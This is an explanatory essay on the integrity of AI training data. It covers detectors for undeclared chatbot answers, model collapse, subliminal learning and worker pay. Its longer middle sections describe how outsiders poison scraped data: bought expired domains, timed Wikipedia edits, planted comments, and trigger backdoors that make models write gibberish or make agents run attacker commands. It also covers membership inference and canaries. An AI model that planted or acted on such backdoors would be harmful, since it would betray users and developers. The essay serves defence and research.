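Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 answers, and the buyer's detector catches 90% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 10% of the answers are machine-written, the detector flags 900 of those 1,000 and 90 of the 9,000 human answers, so 91% of the flags are correct. If only 1% are machine-written, it flags 90 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 human answers, so 52% of the flagged answers are human work, even though the detector's likelihood ratio is still 90.

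The table adds a detector closer to the results for Pangram, which catches 60% and has a false positive rate of 0.02%:

| Detector | Share machine-written | Correct flags | False flags | Machine-written answers missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 10% | 900 | 90 | 100 | 91% |
| Catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 1% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% |
| Catches 60%, 0.02% false alarms | 10% | 600 | 2 | 400 | 99.7% |
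| Catches 60%, 0.02% false alarms | 1% | 60 | 2 | 40 | 97% |

False alarms also accumulate as a worker submits more answers. If errors are independent, an honest worker who submits 200 answers has an 87% chance of at least one false flag when the false positive rate is 1%, and a 4% chance when it is 0.02%. The errors may not be independent, since someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will be flagged repeatedly. The buyer also has to decide how to treat texts that a detector labels "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found much higher false positive rates when such texts counted as AI use.

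A wrongly flagged worker may lose the job and have no way to appeal. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which Scale AI labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". A flag is therefore better used to decide whose drafts and logs to examine than as grounds for dismissal. If flags are used that way, OpenAI's ban on detectors seems too strict, because its reviewers have to rely on their own judgement instead. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting AI-written text, though reviewers who see such text all day may well do better. OpenAI could have another reason for the ban, since some of its contractors handle real users' conversations and it presumably does not want those pasted into another company's website.

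A buyer can also use a detector to estimate how much of a delivery is machine-written, without accusing anyone. If *p* is the share of machine-written answers, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of all answers that it flags is

q = p × c + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (c − f)

If a detector catches 90% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, a delivery with 6% of its answers flagged is about (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 5.6% machine-written. A contract could reduce the payment when this estimate exceeds a set maximum. But the estimate depends on the assumed catch rate. If the workers have moved to a new model and the detector catches only 30% of its answers, the same 6% implies that about 17% of the delivery is machine-written.

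### Model collapse

Developers routinely train on machine-written text, so it is unclear how much harm it does when undeclared. In the Prolific study, the summaries classed as machine-written kept more of the essential keywords, 40.1% against 31.2%. The clearest loss is that the buyer paid for human knowledge or judgement and did not get it. If the buyer uses the answers to measure how well its model matches human experts, it will instead measure how closely the model resembles another chatbot.

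A more dramatic possibility is *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' output no longer reflect the original data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

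When models are trained on other models' output, rare material disappears first. If one answer in 1,000 uses an unusual but correct method, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 answers, the chance that none of them uses the method is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a new model trained only on those answers has no examples of the method, and neither do its successors. Repeated sampling narrows the data even if no single model makes an obvious mistake.

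But Shumailov and colleagues mostly discarded the human text after each round of this experiment. When they kept 10% of it, the model deteriorated much less. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that developers are more likely to add new data to the old than to replace it. They trained small language models on children's stories both ways, and the models got worse only when each round's output replaced the earlier data.

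They also proved the point for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the last, the expected error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the total, so the error it adds shrinks as 1/*n*². The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. After ten generations, replacement multiplies the error by ten and accumulation by about 1.55.

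Keeping original human data in the training set is a good answer to the fear that some chatbot text in a purchased dataset will ruin a model. A large developer has years of older human text, and one bad delivery is not equivalent to replacing that text with model output ten times in a row. But the developer has to know which data are original. In a specialised field, the commissioned answers may be nearly all the human data there is, and if they are falsely labelled, the developer cannot deliberately keep the human part. The realistic harm is therefore a gradual loss of variety in narrow subjects.

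### Subliminal learning

Machine-written data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They kept only numbers in the required format and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Harmful behaviour also passed on. The researchers trained another model to write insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and had it generate numbers too. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a model on the rest. That model gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for a model trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

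The effect depended on the two models having the same base, meaning the same parameters before the final training. Numbers from one family of models generally did not affect another. The mathematics shows why a shared base matters. Let the first model, the teacher, differ from the base by a small change *d* in its parameters. On any set of inputs, its outputs then differ from the base model's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a matrix that records how each output changes with each parameter. The second model, the student, starts from the base and learns to imitate those outputs. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes its parameters by

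η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs depend on them in a different way, and the result no longer follows.

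For purchased data, it therefore matters which chatbot a dishonest worker used. If someone paid to train one company's model pastes in answers from a competitor's, subliminal learning is unlikely, though the visible content can still do harm. The risk is greater when workers use the buyer's own product, as OpenAI's contractors might with ChatGPT, because the model being trained may share that product's base model. Cloud and colleagues used thousands of examples from a single teacher, so a few pasted answers among many human ones would probably have a much weaker effect. Reading the answers for bad content won't remove the risk of subliminal learning. The buyer needs to know which model wrote them, which is a good reason to include the question in the supplier manifest and for vendors to make it safe for workers to answer honestly.

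### Pay and working conditions

Some of the fraud may be a response to how companies treat data workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the American union CWA and the organisation TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Workers in that position can gain a lot from using a chatbot and may see it as the only way to keep up. The union has an interest in the conclusion, and the survey did not measure cheating, but the workers reported the same pressure that reviewers of food fraud found in suppliers with thin margins.

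The market in rented accounts is the strongest case for equal pay and legal access, which would remove most of the reason to rent one. A Canadian account is worth renting because pay differs between countries. Lack of access to the platforms also matters. Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, closed in Kenya in March 2024, and AlgorithmWatch suggests that this may explain why so many of the people offering to work on other people's accounts are Kenyan.

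Low pay explains chatbot use less well. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey on both platforms, or $15 an hour, and estimated chatbot use at under 10% on one and over 80% on the other. The Mechanical Turk workers of 2023 also earned about $15 an hour. A platform's recruitment and policing probably matter more than the pay for a single task, although someone whose other jobs pay badly may rush through a fairly paid one. Cox's contractors also gave motives other than money. The one who had used a chatbot also spoke of feeling "no joy in the work", and the one who sabotaged ratings had felt guilty about doing such work at all.

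Better working conditions are unlikely to replace checks, but they could make them easier to interpret. If a vendor gives workers enough paid time for a task, an answer that arrives in two minutes looks more suspicious. The vendor could also accept openly labelled edits of chatbot drafts at a lower rate, which would give workers an alternative to lying. A large vendor could test these ideas by giving randomly chosen workers longer deadlines or hourly pay, then comparing how often a detector flags their answers and those of other workers. The detector would not need to be very accurate, as long as it had the same error rates in both groups.

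## Screening scraped data for planted material

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to plant material in scraped data. Unlike a buyer of commissioned answers, a developer who scrapes text has no vendor to question, no drafts to ask for and no payment to withhold. The developer has to catch planted material by examining the text itself or by controlling how and when a crawler collects it.

### How outsiders reach a dataset

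Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Sharing the pictures would be expensive and might breach privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them separately, sometimes years after the maintainer made the list. Whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the user receives.

When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten popular datasets. Older datasets had more expired domains, but even COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to collect, had enough on the day of its release that someone with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images.

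The researchers bought a few of these domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They also replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of a dataset and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on the complete copies it publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that well-timed edits could have been preserved in 6.5% of English articles, and in a median of 8.2% of articles across the languages they studied. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep any real attacker well below these figures.

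A third route is to post text in the comment sections of other people's articles, which doesn't require an attacker to own a site or know a crawler's schedule.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed. It belonged to a domain reseller who was using it to show advertisements.

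### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments had usually measured poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for instance, poisoned 0.1% of it. If an attack's success depended on the share, large models would be fairly safe because they train on so much text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), so an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to reach 0.1%.

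Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered rather than their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

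At every size, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers judged success by *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and with 250 documents it rose by more than 200 in all four model sizes. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

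It is not fully clear why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The attacker probably also benefits because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little reason to unlearn the response.

The pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. The team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also planted examples in fine-tuning, a form of post-training on sample answers, so that a model would comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in the fine-tuning experiments. This result also matters for commissioned data, because contractors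 often write fine-tuning examples.

The main result still covers less than its headline suggests. Anthropic describes the gibberish behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training. The 13-billion-parameter models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training.

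### What survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of their four attacks to have a measurable effect after post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. An attack that made the model useless on demand persisted even at 0.001%.

Two studies found that later training can undo much of the damage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after further training on clean preference data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, which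 teaches a model to answer requests, the gap was under three points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October, found the opposite trend with size. They trained models to work as agents that carry out commands on a computer, and poisoned only the pretraining data. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. It survived three kinds of clean post-training, and it grew stronger with size when 0.1% of the data was poisoned:

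| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text that can occur in a user's request | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. At the lengths Hu and colleagues used, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. One model they trained with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger produced the command for 1.4% of requests. Another run with 20 times as many documents gave 0.8%, so figures this low are mostly noise.

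The difference between the two trends may come from what the attacker planted. A preference for one company competes with everything else a model learns about both companies, but a trigger seldom appears in clean post-training data, so post-training has little chance to correct the model's response to it. If that is right, post-training is a better defence against slanted opinions than against backdoors, though developers shouldn't rely on it for either.

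Planted false facts can affect a model without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Some subjects are probably easier targets than others. The study's supplement shows that common terms for depression and strokes appear often in The Pile, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. A few false pages about an obscure drug would therefore have less correct text to compete with.

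### Whether planted text gets in

One objection is that in all these studies, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker can't do that, and most web pages never reach a model. Anthropic similarly argues that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their material included, not writing enough examples.

Graf and colleagues measured this for comments. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies, and ran the pages through the public filters used to make the training data for OLMo 3:

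| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

If each page tried at random has a 0.13% chance of carrying planted text into the training data, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 in. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,500 comments, and spammers already work on that scale. Uncertainty about any single page doesn't protect the developer, because the attacker can keep posting.

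However, the calculation understates the difficulty of the attack. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, whose spam controls might have blocked many of the comments. Their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 of those documents. The stronger agent backdoor also took about 500,000 documents. At the same survival rate, an attacker would have to try 385 million pages and post 13 million comments, which would be hard to hide.

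The objection therefore holds for large attacks through comments but is weak for small ones. It is even weaker for datasets that publish their list of addresses, because someone who buys an expired domain knows its pages are on the list. However, Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements doesn't reach training data, because crawlers that save plain text don't capture it.

### Open campaigns in 2026

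Some people now try to poison training data openly. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) describes a project, launched in January, that asks website owners to add hidden links leading AI crawlers to a stream of faulty computer code. On its website, the project says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It is not known how many sites have joined or whether the code has made any model worse.

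AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers, and that such groups had once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training data, because a search summary can draw on newly retrieved pages, so a false page can affect it the same day. No public report seems to have confirmed a backdoor planted in a commercial model through scraped data.

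Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and for that the share of poisoned text does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training data is corrupted. In a simple mathematical setting, the damage is tiny when ε is small. Training moves the parameters to the lowest point of an error curve, and a little poison shifts them by an amount proportional to ε. The curve is flat at its lowest point, so the error rises only with the square of the shift:

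extra error ≈ constant × ε²

Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The real models did not quite follow this rule, as their loss of quality, measured by perplexity, fitted a non-integer power of ε. Halder and colleagues suggest that this can happen when much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. The damage still grew with the poisoned share, so a general sabotage campaign has to add more poison as the whole dataset grows. It also has to advertise for helpers, which lets developers collect the same material and train a filter on it.

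### Why random inspection fails

Food inspectors can find common fraud with very few samples. If a share *p* of the goods is bad, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one bad item is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the EU honey survey, 46% of consignments were suspicious. If 46% of the honey on a market really is adulterated and the test makes no mistakes, testing five random samples has a 95% chance (1 − 0.54⁵) of detecting at least one adulterated sample.

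For scraped text, take the largest models in the 250-document study and assume that each document has 1,000 tokens. The 260 billion tokens then make 260 million documents, and about one in a million is bad. A million random checks find at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − 250 / 260,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 62%

For a 95% chance of finding the planted document, inspectors would need to make about 3.1 million checks. At a minute each, that is a year's work for about 29 people, and it assumes they would recognise the document when they saw it.

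Finding one planted document also leaves nearly all the others in place. In the 250-document study, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. To cut 250 planted documents to 100 by reading at random, inspectors would have to read 60% of the dataset, or 156 million documents. If 250 were still enough in a dataset ten times as large, inspectors would have to read ten times as many documents.

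Random inspection is still useful for finding common faults. A sample of 300 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of the data. It also gives a fair estimate of how much spam or machine-written text a crawl contains. For planted material, a developer needs to check every document or block the route the material came through.

### Fixed copies and delayed snapshots

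A *hash* is a short digital fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If a maintainer lists each picture's hash beside its address, users can discard any picture that has changed since. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the downloader that most users rely on. But the check is optional, and three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

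Requiring an exact hash match discards many usable images, because most changes are harmless. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so an exact-match rule would discard 62% of the images still online. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the images that didn't match. Looser fingerprints tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design an image that still matches. A developer that can lawfully store its own copy avoids the problem. Neither hashes nor stored copies help if the page was already poisoned when the maintainer first saw it.

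The simplest way to keep vandalism out of a copy of Wikipedia is to hold the copy for a day and then apply trusted editors' corrections. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after a wait of five minutes. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help. English Wikipedia takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so a badly timed malicious edit would usually be removed before its article was copied, which would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. Both methods work less well for neglected articles and for languages with few volunteers. The researchers reported the weakness to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia acknowledged it, but the researchers report no change to its copying process.

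For pages outside Wikipedia, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing repeated crawls of the same page and treating new comments as riskier. Nobody seems to have measured how much planted material this catches. Ordinary websites lack Wikipedia's volunteers, who remove bad edits, so a planted comment may still be there, unchanged, a month later.

### Filters, duplicates and trusted sources

The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments that had survived conversion to plain text. They also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguished planted text from the rest. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each comment was on a different page and no two whole documents matched. Comparing shorter passages might catch identical comments, but an attacker can vary the wording.

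False alarms do less harm in a filter for planted text than in a detector of cheating workers, because nobody loses a job over them. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of 260 million documents, it flags 260,000 good ones along with at most 250 bad ones, so almost every flag is wrong. The developer can still delete every flagged document and lose only about 0.1% of its data. False alarms do more harm to text in a small language or an unusual dialect, which a filter may flag far more often and which the developer can't easily replace.

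An attacker can send more documents, so the filter has to catch a large share of them. To leave no more than 100, it must catch 60% of 250, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. The text may also be hard to recognise. Hu and colleagues found that planted documents written as ordinary prose worked better than more conspicuous ones. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test text on them in advance, as the honey exporters did with accredited laboratories.

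Some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training on them, which is a partial alternative to screening. When Graf and colleagues tested this, it removed the gibberish and other unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Rephrasing would therefore stop the kind of attack in the 250-document study more reliably than medical misinformation.

Developers can also give less weight to sources that anyone can write to. Because the number of planted documents matters, using only half of the anonymous pages should cut 250 planted ones to about 125. By the same reasoning, repeating a trusted source several times in training repeats any poison in it. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, so a developer could keep those and drop medical claims from unknown sites. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only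 if it appears on many separate sites. This would make attacks harder, but it would also remove true information that only one site publishes. Neither paper tested these rules. The most direct way to handle comments is to remove them before training, though the developer would lose some useful discussion.

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes making filters for malicious content compulsory. The measured results don't yet support a particular standard. Even the filters that treated planted and ordinary comments almost alike would meet a rule that only required a filter.

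A better requirement would be for developers to test their own process. A developer could write 1,000 harmless, marked documents that resemble different kinds of attack, add them to a raw crawl, and count how many reach the training set. The developer should then remove them before training.

### Tests after training

Ordinary tests of a finished model do not reveal that it was poisoned. In Hu and colleagues' largest models, the poisoned versions averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Alber and colleagues also found that their corrupted medical models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

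Testers don't know what the trigger is, so they would have to search for it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 30 years. Better search methods can shorten this. Testing the model on realistic work may also reveal a trigger made of ordinary text, but a rare string is much less likely to turn up that way.

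A developer that suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it by training the model further on clean data, among other methods. In the language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A developer can't tell from this result how much clean training is enough.

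Hu and colleagues think watching what an agent does is more practical. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command before it can do damage. The operator can confine the agent to an isolated computer, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve risky commands. Someone who approves hundreds of commands a day may stop reading them, so isolation is probably more dependable than approval.

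A chatbot that gives false medical advice doesn't run any commands, so an operator has to check what it writes. Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This method works for both deliberate and accidental errors, but it needs a trustworthy database, which few subjects outside medicine have.

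## Testing whether a model was trained on particular data

People outside an AI company usually see only its finished models. An author may suspect that a model learned from a pirated copy of her book, or a developer that paid a vendor for exclusive answers may suspect that the vendor also sold them to a competitor. Neither can search the training data, so they have to infer what was in it from how the model behaves.

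### Membership inference on single texts

Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learns from. Membership inference uses this effect to test whether a particular text was in the training data. If the model predicts the text unusually well, the tester infers that it probably was. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that membership inference could work on classification models from Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Researchers call such tests "attacks" because they can reveal private facts, such as whose hospital records a model learned from.

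A language model predicts clichés and simple sentences well even if it didn't train on them. To correct for this, a tester can compare the model's prediction of a text with another model's or with its own predictions for slightly altered copies of the text, or score only the least predictable words. All these methods need the probability the model gives each word, which services that return only text don't provide.

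Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used the Pythia models, which were trained on The Pile, so they knew which texts were in the training data. They measured success by the *AUC*, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text left out of training. Random guessing would give 0.5. No test exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On The Pile as a whole, the best test reached 0.558 against the largest model (12 billion parameters).

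Part of the reason is that developers train on enormous datasets and usually go through them about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts also overlap. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles left out of training appeared somewhere in the training data. Much of a text's wording may therefore be in the training data even if the text itself is not.

### Why early results looked better

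Earlier researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7. They needed comparison texts the model had certainly not seen, so they often chose texts written after the developer had collected its data. But newer texts mention new events and use new words, so a model predicts them less well for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards as the unseen texts, the best test's AUC against the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

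In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed the problem more directly by comparing older Wikipedia articles with articles written after 2023. The Pythia models had been trained on neither set, so a sound test would have scored about 0.5. A leading test scored 0.7, wrongly identifying the older articles as training data, because it was detecting the articles' dates. Unsuitable reference samples can mislead a honey test in a similar way.

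### What a stronger attack achieves

These poor results could have been the fault of weak tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, therefore tried one of the strongest known, which works as follows:

1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts.
2. For each text, record how well the models that trained on it predict it, and how well the others do.
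3. Check which of the two groups the suspect model resembles more.

Researchers trained more than 4,000 models, with up to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each test. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Repeating the training data made detection easier. When a smaller model was trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

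Even the test's highest-confidence results were often wrong. In one experiment, about half of a pool of some 14 million texts had been used in training. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be training data, 713 had been used and 287 had not. Because the pool was roughly evenly split, the likelihood ratio for these texts is 713/287, or about 2.5, which is weak support even by the standards of honey testing.

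An outsider could rarely run this test on a commercial model, because it would mean training dozens of similar models on similar data, at great expense and without knowing the developer's methods. Cheaper tests also work poorly on most text. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), researchers set several tests to flag 1% of unseen texts. The best one caught 4% of the scientific papers from arXiv that a Pythia model had trained on, a likelihood ratio of 4. It caught up to 60% of the computer code, but a check that ignored the model had an AUC of 0.79 on that code, so the seen and unseen code must have differed in other ways too.

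### Dataset inference over many texts

A weak signal can become a strong one if a tester averages it over enough texts. Maini and colleagues call this *dataset inference*, and they designed it for people such as authors, who own many passages:

1. The author gives a neutral tester two sets of passages. One comes from the published book and the other from unpublished writing of the same kind, such as rejected drafts.
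2. The tester runs many membership tests on half of each set and works out which ones separate the two.
3. The tester combines those tests into a single score for each passage in the remaining halves.
4. A statistical test checks whether the average scores of the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose that the combined score has an AUC of only 0.53. If the scores in both sets follow bell curves of equal width, the two averages are about 0.106 standard deviations apart. With *n* passages on each side, the expected gap, measured in units of its own random error, is

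0.106 × √(n / 2)

For 100 passages this is 0.75, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. For 1,000 passages it is 2.4, and that probability falls to about 0.9%.

Maini and colleagues combined 52 membership tests and tried the method on all 20 parts of The Pile. With 1,000 passages, it correctly identified the training data every time, at a threshold that allows a 10% false positive rate. When they compared two sets of unseen passages from each part, there were no false positives. But with only 20 comparisons, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 15%, by the rule of 3/*n*.

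More seriously, averaging magnifies every difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to training. If an author's drafts are slightly clumsier than the published chapters, and this alone gives an AUC of 0.53, then 1,000 passages will make an innocent developer look guilty. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the two sets are of the same kind and nobody else has seen the unpublished one. The Pile met these conditions because its creators had randomly set some texts aside in advance, which few authors will have done.

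### The unknown false positive rate

Measuring how often a test gives a false positive for a particular model requires retraining that model many times without the disputed text and counting how often the test still comes out positive. Outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do this. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) examine three substitutes for retraining and reject them all. They conclude that no membership test on ordinary text can give convincing evidence against a commercial model, however good future tests become.

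Comparing suspect texts with newer ones fails because the two sets differ in date. Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection reduces this difference, but this method can only help owners who published in that short period. The official end date may also be wrong, or the developer may have copied a given website long before it. If the developer copied the site before the suspect texts appeared, none of them were in the training data, even if the developer used the site's older pages.

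The last substitute is to compare a published text with versions that the author could equally well have published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because their publication spread the real name through the web text the model learned from, such as reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

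Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests frequently flag items that merely resemble training data. An accused developer could demonstrate this in court by running the auditor's test on similar items that it had never trained on.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for evidence meant to persuade a court, but these tests still have other uses. An author deciding whether to question a developer, or a regulator choosing which of 20 companies to inspect, can reasonably act on much weaker evidence. A wrong guess at that stage leads to an unnecessary letter or inspection, which is less harmful than a judgment against an innocent company.

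### Random canaries

A *canary* is a unique random string that an owner places in data so that a model trained on it can later be recognised. It avoids the problem of the unknown false positive rate because the owner, not the tester, creates the comparison texts, and does so at random. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, draws one to hide in the code of an article's web page, and never publishes the other 999. Later, a tester ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability that a model gives to each.

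If the model never trained on the article, it may still favour some strings over others for reasons nobody understands. But whatever its preferences, only one string can rank first. The newspaper's draw had no influence on the model, so the chance that it happened to pick that string is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the owner draws one of *N* strings and counts any place in the top *k* as a positive result, the false positive rate is at most

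k / N

The test can be run without knowing what was in the training data or retraining a model. Counting a rank in the top ten of 1,000 as a positive result, for example, gives a false positive rate of 1%.

The calculation is valid only if the owner draws the string at random. The owner should be able to prove this, for instance by leaving the full list and the result of the draw with a third party before publication. Otherwise a dishonest owner could wait for the model and then invent 999 alternatives to which it assigns low probability. The string must also be meaningless, so that people don't discuss it elsewhere as they do Harry Potter.

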